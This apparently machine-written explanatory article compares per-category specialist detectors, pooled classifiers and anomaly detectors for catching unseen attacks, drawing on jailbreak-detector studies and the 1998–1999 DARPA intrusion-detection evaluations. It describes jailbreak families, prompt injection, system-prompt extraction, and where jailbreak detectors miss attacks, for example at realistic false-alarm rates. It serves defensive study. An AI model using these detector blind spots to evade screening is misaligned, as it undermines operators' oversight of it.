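# Detecting unseen classes of attack: one detector per category or one general detector

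## Attack classes, detectors and false alarms

Attack detection is the automatic sorting of hostile inputs from legitimate ones. Researchers have built software for it since the 1980s, at first for computers and networks, and companies that run language models now screen prompts to their chatbots in much the same way. A defender can build a separate detector for each known kind of attack or a single detector meant to cover them all. Either way, the defender must expect attacks that fit no existing category.

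A chatbot operator might collect examples of three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to make a language model give output that its safety training forbids. In role-play jailbreaks, the user asks the model to act as a character without scruples. Encoded-text jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher or in base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. The model can read such text, but its safety training may not have covered it. Optimized-suffix jailbreaks end in a string that a search algorithm found by testing many candidates against a model. The operator builds detectors from these examples. Attackers then start using a kind of jailbreak that the operator has no examples of, in which they spread a request over a whole conversation, starting with innocuous questions and leading the model step by step to the forbidden answer.

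The taxonomy of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US standards institute NIST (2025) includes all four techniques. It also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the application developer's, either in a message to the model or in a web page or document it reads. The security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of threats to language-model applications, for the third time running, though recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* (2026).

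### Attack classes

An attack class is a category in a defender's taxonomy that groups attacks by a shared method or goal. Taxonomies differ, so an attack that counts as a new class in one may be a variant of a known class in another. NIST files role-play under "competing objectives", where the model's tendency to follow instructions conflicts with its safety goals, and encoded text under "mismatched generalization", where the model understands an input that its safety training did not cover. Researchers who test defenses mostly use flatter lists. *TERM* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defense, has seven families, with separate entries for a persona attack, ciphers, optimized suffixes and requests in other languages. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) has twelve, but three of those are the same persuasion technique with a different language model writing the prompts.

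An unseen attack class is a kind of attack with no examples in the detector's training data or in the data used to set its threshold. The conversation-long jailbreak is unseen for the chatbot operator, even if other defenders have known about it for years. Researchers simulate this with a held-out-class test, in which they remove one whole class from the training data and use it only for testing. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) applied this test to five types of jailbreak, holding out each type once.

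Attacks also change over time in real use. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and chatbot traffic from 2023 and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. This decline was slow, and most of the jailbreaks in their data came from a community that reworked its own earlier prompts, so the result is better evidence about gradual drift than about entirely new methods of attack.

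### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each input a number, the score, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a fixed value, the threshold. Snort, a popular network intrusion detector, does this to find scans, in which an attacker probes many machines for weaknesses. Its score is the number of different addresses a source has contacted within a time window. *MINDS*, by Ertöz, Eilertson and colleagues, describes default settings of a three-second window and a threshold of four. An attacker who probes one machine a minute never reaches that threshold. If the administrator lengthens the window or lowers the threshold, Snort will detect slower scans but also flag more legitimate programs that contact several machines.

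The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate over all possible thresholds. Axelsson pointed out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that every ROC curve runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. The curve for a detector that flags inputs at random is the diagonal between those corners, so a useful detector's curve has to lie above it.

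Papers often reduce the curve to the area under it, the AUROC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC can badly mislead a defender because it averages over false positive rates that nobody would accept in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that reads a language model's internal activations, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of benign prompts from real users. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family of suffix attacks but detected only 11.4% of them. The missed attacks scored just below the threshold, so lowering it enough to raise the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased the detection rate to 100%.

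The same experiment shows why an overall detection rate is a poor guide to the rate for any one class. At that threshold, MTK's average detection rate over the twelve families was 57%, but it detected 93.6% of prompts from AutoDAN, a method that optimizes readable text, and 3.4% of requests translated into Zulu.

### Three designs and the data they need

A specialist detector recognizes one attack class. A specialist ensemble is a set of these detectors with a combination rule, a formula that turns their scores into one verdict, such as taking the highest score or the sum. The chatbot operator would train one specialist on role-play, another on encoded text and another on suffixes. This requires labeled examples of every class, so someone must first define the classes and sort the attacks into them. Each additional specialist also adds its own false alarms.

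A pooled classifier is a single classifier that learns to separate all known attacks from benign input. Each example needs only the label "attack" or "benign", so the operator can combine all three collections. Piet and colleagues give PromptGuard as an example of a binary classifier trained on jailbreak data.

The normality model is trained only on legitimate input and flags whatever departs from it. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) applies this idea to language models. Its detector, FrameShield, builds a reference space from the way benign prompts frame their requests and treats jailbreaks as anomalies. Legitimate input is usually plentiful, but the training data has to be free of attacks, or the model will learn some of them as normal. Chan, Mahoney and Arshad (2003), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Anomaly Detection*, warned that such clean data may be hard to get.

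The pooled classifier and the normality model are both "general" detectors, in that each is supposed to cover every attack. But the pooled classifier generalizes from past attacks and the normality model from past legitimate use, so there is no reason to expect them to miss the same things. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, uses "specialized" in a different sense from this section. It applies the term to dedicated products such as jailbreak detectors, as opposed to general-purpose language models like GPT-5.4 that do the same job. A dedicated jailbreak detector still covers many attack classes at once, so it is not specialized in the way the detectors in the ensemble above are.

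This division of labor goes back to early work on intrusion detection. Dorothy Denning's 1987 model kept a historical profile of each user, compared every new audit record (a log entry of something done on the system) with the profile, and reported anomalies. The normality model developed from this approach, called anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual as suspect. Misuse detection starts instead with descriptions of known attacks, and includes both the specialist ensemble and the pooled classifier. Experts at first wrote the descriptions by hand, as signatures. Later systems learned them from records that people had labeled "normal" or "intrusive". Ertöz and colleagues remark that this labeling can take many experts an enormous amount of time.

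The usual summary is that misuse detection works reliably on known attacks but fails on new ones, whereas anomaly detection can find new attacks but raises more false alarms. Chan and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the anomaly detector's lack of information about intent. It can flag an unusual event, such as a payroll run at midnight, but cannot determine whether the event is hostile.

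A description of known attacks can be narrow or broad, so the first half of the summary is too strong. In 2002, Snort's rule for the Slapper worm missed variants that used ports other than the worm's usual network port, 2002. Ertöz and colleagues note that a single broader rule could have caught the variants, but with a higher false positive rate. Misuse detectors can therefore catch some attacks beyond the examples they were built from, at the risk of more false alarms. A large part of the difference between designs is how many of these attacks they catch for a given number of false alarms.

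### Why false alarms decide the matter

Because attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, even a detector with a 1% false positive rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 90, and 999,900 benign inputs, of which it flags 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about 0.9%, come from attacks.

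This is Bayes' theorem at work. If *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are attacks = *p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*).

When *p* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is also very small. Lowering the false positive rate therefore increases the share of genuine alarms far more than raising the detection rate does. Perfect detection at the same false positive rate would only lift that share from 0.9% to 1%.

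| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90% |

(Detection rate 90%, one attack per 10,000 inputs.)

Axelsson applied the argument to intrusion detection, using the example of a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. If the false positive rate is 1 in 100,000 and the detector misses nothing, two thirds of the alarms are genuine. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are genuine. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson expected that at that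 rate nobody would care when the alarm went off.

The exact requirement depends on guesses. Axelsson assumed a number of intrusions that seemed reasonable, and knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so drew on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills to estimate it. The requirement also depends on what counts as one event. Ten records may suit a quick attack, but a single prompt may be the wrong unit for detecting a jailbreak that takes a whole conversation. Despite these uncertainties, a 1% false positive rate is still too high when attacks are as rare as in these examples.

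Benchmarks tend to hide how many alarms would be false when attacks are rare, because they include many attacks. The dataset of Piet and colleagues has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, so about one prompt in six is an attack. If a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of benign prompts, roughly 95% of its alarms on that dataset would be correct, compared with 0.9% in a stream with one attack per 10,000 prompts. Piet and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the false positive rate at 1% or 0.1% and comparing the share of jailbreaks each detector misses. At 1%, PromptGuard missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, and their own detector, which they retrained as new prompts came in, missed 0.2%.

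Comparing detection rates without fixing the false positive rate can lead to choosing the wrong detector. In the prompt-injection tests of *BELLS-O*, Lakera Guard detected 95.6% of attacks with a false positive rate of 14.4%, while PIGuard detected 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3%. At those rates, in a million inputs containing 100 attacks, Lakera Guard would find three or four more attacks than PIGuard but raise about 144,000 false alarms, compared with PIGuard's 3,000. Lakera Guard also detected 95.3% of jailbreaks, but it flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. This suggests that its high detection rate came largely from reacting to the form of a prompt. Ordinary users seldom write such prompts, so its false positive rate in service should be much lower than 81.9%.

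Detectors must also be compared at the same false-alarm rate on the same traffic. The usual way to set the rate is to score a sample of benign inputs and choose a threshold that only the permitted share of them exceeds. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this for MTK with a tidy set of written instructions and a limit of 5%, the detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts from real users, depending on the language model. Thresholds set on real traffic kept false alarms much closer to the limit but caught fewer attacks. With the limit at 1%, none of the detectors they tested that read a model's internal signals averaged more than 41.6% detection across the twelve families. These were published attacks that had not been designed to evade the detectors.

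## What makes an attack new to a detector

A detector reads a record of events, such as captured network packets or the text of a prompt, and usually reduces it to a set of measurements called features. An attack leaves a pattern in those features, called its trace. The detector can only respond to the trace, so whether an attack is new to it depends on how closely the trace resembles its training data, not on how long the attack has existed.

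An attack can be new to a detector in three ways. A variant changes the details of a known attack, for example by scanning a network more slowly. A new attack with a familiar trace exploits a different weakness but produces much the same data as an older attack, often because the intruder does the same things after getting in. A new attack with a new trace resembles none of the attacks in the training data, and detectors built from known attacks do worst on it.

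Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested the same detectors on variants and on unseen attack classes. Zaro trained four pooled classifiers, two of them decision-tree ensembles (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks, and set their thresholds for a 1% false positive rate. The training data came from CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of network flows, which summarize the packet counts, sizes and timings of single connections. To make variants, Zaro used search programs to alter the 42 of 82 features that an attacker can influence, changing a typical feature by at most about a factor of two. Even the most effective alterations left detection between 90.9% and 99.7%, depending on the classifier. When Zaro instead removed an attack class from training and tested on it, average detection over six classes was 76.2% for the random forest, 40.2%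 for XGBoost, and 25.8% and 22.8% for the neural networks.

Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, and added the held-out classes only to check that the substitution was sound. The check showed that it wasn't, so a detector's success against altered attacks is poor evidence of how well it will detect unseen classes.

### The 1998 DARPA evaluation

The difference between familiar and new traces was already visible in 1998, when MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran a blind test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defense research agency. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that they could not share real traffic without exposing private information, so they built an isolated network that imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Software simulated hundreds of users, such as secretaries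 editing documents and programmers compiling code, and made a few machines appear to be thousands. The main targets were three real machines running Linux, SunOS and Solaris, which are different versions of Unix. A recorder at the entrance to the simulated base captured the network traffic, and the Solaris machine also kept an audit log of what its programs did.

Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labeled, which they used to write rules or train their systems. They then received two weeks of unlabeled traffic containing 120 attacks, including some of types that had not appeared in the training weeks, and listed the connections they considered hostile.

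| Category | What the attacker does | Attacks in the test | Detection of new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Overloads or crashes a machine or service | 43 | Below 25% |
| User-to-root | Turns an ordinary account into an administrator's | 38 | About the same as old ones |
| Remote-to-local | Gains access to a machine without having an account | 22 | Below 25% |
| Probe | Scans machines for information and weaknesses | 17 | About the same as old ones |

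(Average of the two best systems in each category, at 10 false alarms a day.)

The same systems detected 63% to 93% of old attacks, depending on the category. The test network carried about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so 10 false alarms a day is a false positive rate of roughly 0.015%, much stricter than the 1% common in later studies.

The samples were small. Lippmann and colleagues estimated an uncertainty of 12 to 18 percentage points (two standard deviations) for detection rates over a whole category, and dividing a category into old and new attacks increases that uncertainty. The drop in the denial-of-service and remote-to-local categories is too large for this to explain. But the test included only 17 probes, so it could have missed a moderate drop for new ones.

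Three systems tried to cover all four categories, and all three completely missed nine of the new attack types, including all four that Lincoln Laboratory had invented for the test. In one of those four, HTTP-tunnel, a program on the victim's machine contacted a web server once a day, and the attacker who controlled that server sent back commands disguised as ordinary web pages.

Other missed attacks left traces that would be obvious to a person looking at the traffic. The mailbomb attack sent about 10,000 identical messages to one user within a few seconds, and the process-table attack opened more than 100 simultaneous connections to a service that normally handles brief queries. Lippmann and colleagues thought that some of these attacks should have been relatively easy to detect. The systems missed them because their rules described other attacks.

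Systems sometimes missed even variants of attacks in their training data. For example, most missed a version of an attack called warez that differed from the training examples mainly in the size of the downloaded files.

### Why some new attacks left familiar traces

The new probes came from the scanning programs saint and mscan, which worked much like the scanners in the training data. Most scans, old and new, contacted more than 100 addresses or ports from a single source in a short time. Lincoln Laboratory slowed a few of them to one port every two and a half minutes and shuffled the order of the ports, but the systems detected these too, presumably because one source was still contacting many ports. The test included no scans that spread a handful of probes over several days and sources, so it could not show how the systems would have handled a scan that left a very different trace.

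The new user-to-root attacks exploited different flaws from the old ones, but many had the same outcome. The attacker logged in through the remote login service telnet, ran an encoded script, and gained a root shell, which is an interactive command line with full administrator privileges. One participating system looked for the prompt that a root shell displays and for a line of text that some attack programs printed when they succeeded. It did not have to identify the flaw that the attacker had exploited.

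A familiar trace helps only if the detector uses the right features. Lincoln Laboratory also ran a simple baseline that counted 30 suspicious keywords, similar to those in commercial products of the time. It found fewer than 30% of the user-to-root attacks, even at 500 false alarms a day. The baseline came close to the best research systems only with both better keywords and training on labeled examples.

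The new remote-to-local attacks had no such common ending. One exploited a mail server, another exploited a domain name server, a third guessed a router's password, and a fourth captured keystrokes from a badly configured display system. They belonged to the same category because the attackers all wanted to get in from outside, but their network data had little in common. A detector trained on a known category may therefore not recognize a new attack in that category.

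### An anomaly detector on the Solaris attacks

One participant used a normality model. Its neural networks learned the sequences of audit events that particular Unix programs normally produce, and gave higher scores to sequences that departed further from them. Lincoln Laboratory compared this system with three others on the 22 user-to-root attacks against the Solaris machine.

| System | Attacks detected | False alarms per day |
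|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector, audit log | 100% | Slightly more than 10 |
| Better rule-based system, audit log | 91% | Fewer than 1 |
| Other rule-based system, audit log | 77% | Fewer than 1 |
| Nightly inspection of stored files | 73% | Fewer than 1 |

The anomaly detector found two more attacks than the better rule-based system but raised at least ten times as many false alarms. A difference of two attacks out of 22 is too small to establish that it was the better detector. The result is still impressive for a system without hand-written rules, and Lippmann and colleagues recommended more work on the approach.

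The anomaly detector was never tested on denial-of-service or remote-to-local attacks, the two categories in which the other systems had missed most of the new attacks. Audit logs contain little evidence of denial-of-service attacks, and there were too few remote-to-local attacks on Solaris for a valid comparison. The result therefore does not show that the anomaly detector would have solved the main problem of the evaluation.

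### Evidence that the detector never receives

Lincoln Laboratory designed a second evaluation in 1999 mainly to measure how well systems detected new attacks. It added Windows NT machines and many attacks written for it. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports results for the best system in each category at no more than 10 false alarms a day. On average, these systems detected 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones.

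This time detection fell in every category, including user-to-root. Many of the new attacks were against Windows NT, and most participants had little experience with its logs, so the drop reflects the unfamiliar operating system as well as the new attacks. A later analysis found that the logs contained enough evidence for signatures written for the individual attacks to have detected all but two of the Windows NT attacks, with far fewer than 10 false alarms a day. Nobody had yet written those signatures.

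Lippmann and colleagues used the misses to work out how to predict some failures without running an experiment. A detector will miss an attack if the data it reads contains no evidence of the attack, or if it does not extract the features that would reveal that evidence. Many systems missed an attack that corrupts the tables machines use to find each other on a local network, because they did not monitor the protocol involved. Others missed an attack that crashed the Solaris machine from a telnet session, because they did not reconstruct the commands typed in that session.

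A detector cannot recognize an attack that leaves no evidence in the data it receives. This applies equally to specialist ensembles, pooled classifiers and normality models. If the evidence does reach the detector, detection still depends on how far the attack's trace overlaps with normal activity and on the details of the system.

The choice of features can also make the same attack easier or harder to recognize. In *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) used two datasets that describe the same recorded traffic with different features. They trained a neural network and a random forest with one attack class left out at a time, then measured how much of the missing class each model detected.

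| Removed class | Features | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | Original | 20% | 15% |
| Fuzzers | NetFlow | 76% | 51% |
| Exploits | Original | 90% | 94% |
| Exploits | NetFlow | 81% | 59% |

Switching to features from NetFlow, a standard format for summarizing connections, made unseen exploits harder to detect. It made unseen fuzzers, which send random or malformed input to a program to find weaknesses, much easier to detect. Neither set of features was therefore better for every unseen class.

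Sarhan and colleagues tried to explain such differences with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that the values in one distribution must move to match another. For each removed class, they calculated the distance between the training and test data, averaged over all features. With the NetFlow features, exploits and fuzzers had by far the largest distances and the lowest detection rates, as expected. The relationship was much weaker with the original features, where the Generic class had the largest distance but the neural network still detected 96% of it. The distance is therefore only a rough guide to how new an attack is. Part of the reason may be that the test data contained every class, so removing a very large class changes the distance more than removing a small one.

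### Novel attack types in 2026

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a model that answers fixed questions with probabilities and does not generate text. In *Jev-IDS*, Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) gave Jev descriptions of network flows and asked for the probability that each flow was an attack. They compared Jev with Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general language model, and with a random forest.

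Severo and colleagues took their data from NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of the KDD Cup 1999 dataset, which was built from the 1998 DARPA traffic. Their test set had 874 normal flows and 1,126 attacks. Of these attacks, 300 belonged to types that occur only in the test part of NSL-KDD, and the researchers called these types novel.

| Detector | Labeled examples | Known attacks detected | Novel attacks detected | Normal flows flagged |
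|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | One per category | 79.0% | 74.7% | About 5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | One per category | 86.6% | 71.3% | About 7% |
| Random forest | One per category | 100% | 100% | About 87% |
| Random forest | Full training set | 76.4% | 26.3% | About 2% |

The random forest's perfect score came from flagging almost every flow. It was trained on five flows, one normal and one from each of the four attack categories, and it flagged about 764 of the 874 normal flows. Its precision, the share of alarms that were genuine, was 0.598 on this attack-heavy test set. If one flow in 10,000 were an attack, about 1 alarm in 8,700 would be genuine.

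With the full training set, the random forest raised few false alarms but missed almost three quarters of the novel attacks. Some of these misses were due to the threshold, which Severo and colleagues fixed at a probability of 0.5 for every detector. Over all attacks, the fully trained forest had a slightly higher AUROC than Jev with one example per category (0.964 against 0.950), so a lower threshold might have caught more of the novel types. Only a comparison at equal false positive rates would show how many more.

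Jev's detection rate for novel attacks varied widely by category. With one to eight labeled examples per category, it detected between 15% and 26% of novel remote-to-local attacks, and Gemini detected between 0% and 7%. Gemini did better on several other types, notably probes. Jev's overall advantage on novel attacks was statistically significant with one or two examples per category but not with four or eight.

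Remote-to-local attacks were also the weakest category in 1998. Because NSL-KDD derives from the same traffic, this result measures the same difficulty again and cannot show how common it is on current networks. The novel types were also not entirely unseen, because the prompts included examples of the broader categories, and the models may have encountered the dataset or discussions of it during their original training, since it has been public for many years. Severo and colleagues caution that a type absent from the training data may not involve any fundamentally new behavior.

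### New vulnerabilities and familiar behavior

Researchers often call an attack from an unseen class a "zero-day" attack, but in the security industry the term means an attack that exploits a vulnerability before the software's maker knows about it, leaving zero days to prepare a fix. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) examined 937 zero-day records from 20 years to find out what was new about them. They concluded that the vulnerabilities were new, while the attackers' behavior mostly followed known patterns. About 71% of the vulnerabilities were memory corruption bugs, which let an attacker change parts of a program's memory that should be off limits.

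The main example is Log4Shell, a 2021 vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used logging library. If an attacker got a certain piece of text into a log, the library would fetch code from a server the attacker chose and run it. Nobody had known the library could do this. But attackers have long tried to run their own code on other people's machines, and what they do after succeeding is often similar.

If this is typical, "unknown vulnerability" and "unseen attack class" are poor substitutes for each other. A zero-day attack can leave a trace that a detector has learned from many older attacks, as the new user-to-root attacks did in 1998. An attack from an unseen class may not need an unknown vulnerability, as with the mailbomb attack, which just sent a lot of mail. Counting zero-day vulnerabilities therefore doesn't estimate how often a defender will face a new trace, and a detector that catches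 a zero-day attack has not necessarily generalized to a new class.

The evidence that new attacks behave in familiar ways is weaker than it looks from the number of records. The two large databases that Jibunoh and colleagues used include only incidents that exploited an undisclosed vulnerability, so every record was bound to involve one. The databases mostly describe software flaws, and the researchers based their closer analysis of what was new on 42 incidents they collected themselves. They did not run detectors on recordings of the attacks. An attack can have a familiar goal and still leave a new trace, as HTTP-tunnel did. Attacks with unusual behavior may also be missing from the records because nobody noticed them.

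Jibunoh and colleagues argue that many zero-day attacks look statistically normal, so anomaly detectors will miss them, and that defenders should put more effort into finding vulnerabilities first. One of their examples is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. Their argument is persuasive for attacks that do all their damage through ordinary-looking requests, but less so for attacks like Log4Shell, where a detector may catch the attacker's later actions. They also note that no machine-learning detector was reported to have found Log4Shell in the eight years before its disclosure. But an intrusion detector looks for attacks in progress, so it could not have found the flaw unless someone was exploiting it.

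### Three ways to simulate an unseen class

Researchers cannot collect examples of future attacks, so they have to simulate them. The easiest method is the held-out-class test, which they usually repeat for each class.

The result depends heavily on which classes remain in training. These are Zaro's results for the four classes with enough data, at a 1% false positive rate:

| Held-out class | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN (neural) | FT-Transformer (neural) |
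|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines flood the target at once. Every classifier recognized this attack without having trained on it, probably because ordinary denial of service was still in the training data. When ordinary denial of service was left out instead and the distributed kind was kept, the tree ensembles again succeeded but the neural networks failed. How new an attack is therefore depends on the kind of detector as well as on the training data.

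Chance also affects detection. Zaro repeated each test five times with different random samples of the data. The random forest detected between 81% and 85% of port scans in two runs and between 23% and 26% in the other three, so a single run could have given either result.

A detector can look almost perfect when the held-out classes closely resemble those it was trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector for attacks that trick a language model into revealing the developer's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was held out in turn, AdvGuard detected 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false positives. All four families pursue the same goal, so the three left in training may have much in common with the fourth. Each test also used only about 1,000 benign prompts, so the result is compatible with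 a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.3%.

Even when the classes are very different, they usually come from the same laboratory, network and period. A classifier can learn quirks of the dataset that real attacks would not share, so some researchers hold out entire datasets. Researchers also generally know all the classes when they choose the features, so the held-out class can influence the detector's design without appearing in its training data.

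A split by date avoids some of these problems. The researcher trains on earlier data and tests on later data, so the test contains what attackers and ordinary users did next. This can reveal changes in benign input that a held-out-class test misses. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each class and tested on the rest, false positive rates rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. Detection of known attacks fell only slightly for the tree ensembles, to 99.5% and 99.8%, and it fell to 96.2% for the one neural network tested.

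Splitting the data by date can make a detector look better at catching new classes than it is, because the later period may contain none. Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week on its own labels and reached 99.7% detection at a false positive rate of 0.1% over the following months. The jailbreaks in their dataset were all written by hand and fit in a single message. When they tested the detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers.

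Attacks written for the test come closest to a real surprise, because the detector's developers cannot tune their system to them in advance. They also take a long time to prepare. In 1998, Lincoln Laboratory spent between a week and a month on each attack, including the time needed to make it run reliably and to create normal traffic that used the same services. Such tests therefore contain few attacks, and the results depend on which ones the designers thought of. For 1999, the laboratory redesigned several user-to-root attacks to hide from the previous year's network-based systems, so the detection rates for these attacks reflect how the systems cope with a well-informed opponent and may be too low for ordinary ones.

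Such attacks also stop being new once they are published. The novel attack types in NSL-KDD still include many that were new in 1998, although developers have had more than 25 years to study them.

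## One detector per attack category

A defender with labeled examples of several attack classes can train a detector for each class and combine their scores into a single decision. None of these detectors is trained to recognize an unseen class, so whether the ensemble catches such an attack depends on the scores they give it and the rule for combining those scores.

### Building the specialists

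The defender first splits the training data by class. Each specialist needs examples of its own class and of benign input, and the defender must decide whether to also include the other attacks as examples to ignore. If they are left out, the specialist learns only how its own class differs from benign input, and it may also react to other attacks that differ in a similar way. Including them makes the specialist better at telling its class from the others, but less likely to react to an unseen attack that resembles one of those others. *MoJE* (Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024) left the other attacks out and trained each jailbreak specialist on one collection of jailbreaks and on the benign prompts.

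Splitting the data leaves some specialists with very few examples. The training set of NSL-KDD, the cleaned version of the KDD Cup 1999 data, has 45,927 denial-of-service records but only 995 remote-to-local and 52 user-to-root ones. *Attack-Specialized Deep Learning with Ensemble Fusion for Network Anomaly Detection* (Dissanayake and Thayasivam, 2025) enlarges the small classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between similar real ones. The artificial examples can help a specialist learn the known attacks, but they contain no information about unrecorded attack methods.

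A defender who uses one detector per attack category can choose different features for each. The KDD Cup 1999 data describe every network connection with 41 features, and the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning* explains which attacks they are meant to reveal. Denial-of-service attacks and most probes make many connections in a short time, so they show up in counts of recent connections to the same machine or service. Some counts cover the past two seconds, and others cover the last 100 connections to a machine, which helps detect slow scans. Remote-to-local and user-to-root attacks usually involve a single connection and are hidden in its content, so the data also include features such as the number of failed logins and whether the user obtained a root shell.

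A detector for one class can leave out features that are irrelevant to that class. In *Using Attack-Specific Feature Subsets for Network Intrusion Detection*, Shin and Lee (2006) selected a small set of features for each class with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. They reported that this worked especially well on totally unknown attacks, compared with using one set of features for all classes, possibly because a model with fewer irrelevant features is less likely to learn chance patterns in its training data.

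The type of model can also differ between detectors. Dissanayake and Thayasivam used a large neural network for denial of service and a much smaller one for user-to-root attacks, because a large network could memorize the few user-to-root examples. Their probe detector averages the outputs of a neural network and three simpler models, with the most weight on the network. For each collection of jailbreaks, Cornacchia and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and an XGBoost model, and kept whichever did better.

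### A threshold for each class

With a separate score for each class, the defender can set a lower threshold for more dangerous attacks. Suppose a specialist estimates a probability *p* that an input belongs to its class. If a missed attack costs *m* and a false alarm costs *f*, raising an alarm is worthwhile when *p·m* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*f*, which means when

*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*).

*Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999) lists such costs, as set by the organizers of the KDD Cup 1999 contest. Missing a remote-to-local attack cost 4 points, and mistaking a normal connection for one cost 2, so an alarm was worthwhile when the probability of an attack was above one third. For user-to-root attacks, the costs were 3 and 2, so the threshold was 40%. For probes and denial of service, both errors cost the same, so the threshold was 50%. A pooled classifier that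 outputs only "attack" or "benign" has to use one threshold for all four categories.

The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate for the traffic the detectors see in deployment. A specialist trained on data with many attacks will overestimate the probability of an attack when attacks are rare. The defender can avoid this problem by setting each specialist's threshold from its scores on recent benign traffic. JBShield, a jailbreak detector that uses a language model's internal activations, also calibrates separately for each jailbreak family.

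The false alarms of the specialists add up. From the results that Dissanayake and Thayasivam give for their four specialists, it is possible to work out how many of the 9,711 normal connections in the NSL-KDD test set each one flagged:

| Specialist | Detection rate for its class | Normal connections flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 90% | about 280 | 2.9% |
| Probe | 93% | about 295 | 3.0% |
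| Remote-to-local | 92% | about 450 | 4.6% |
| User-to-root | 72% | about 48 | 0.5% |

An operator who investigated every alarm would have checked about 11% of normal traffic if the specialist detectors' false alarms never overlapped, and 4.6% if they overlapped completely.

### Four combination rules

Scores from different specialists are often not comparable. A score of 0.3 may be common on benign input for one specialist and very rare for another. Before combining the scores, the defender can convert each one into the share of benign inputs that score at least as high on that specialist, or rescale each specialist's scores to the same average and spread on benign input.

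The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when any specialist detector does. If the detectors' scores are comparable, this is the same as applying one threshold to the highest score. The detector with the highest score also provides a diagnosis of the attack's category.

Another way to combine detectors is to add their scores, as the OWASP Core Rule Set does. This is a free collection of rules for web application firewalls such as ModSecurity. Its rules look for signs of particular attacks on websites, such as database commands typed into a form. Each rule that matches a request adds five points if its severity is critical, four for an error, three for a warning and two for a notice. The firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold.

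With the default threshold of five points for incoming requests, one critical match is enough, so the Core Rule Set behaves much like the maximum rule. Summing makes a difference when only less severe rules match, or when the administrator has raised the threshold. A rule that almost matches adds nothing, so the total leaves out much of the weak evidence that a sum of continuous scores would include.

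A meta-classifier is a second model that learns from labeled examples how to combine the specialists' scores. It might learn, for example, that a middling score from the probe specialist matters only when the denial-of-service score is also high. The defender has to train it on records that the specialists have not seen, because specialists' scores tend to be overconfident on their own training data. The usual method is to divide the data into parts, train the specialists on all but one part, score that part, and repeat until every record has a score. But the attacks in this data all belong to known classes, so if an unseen attack produces a different pattern of scores, the meta-classifier will have had no labeled examples of that pattern.

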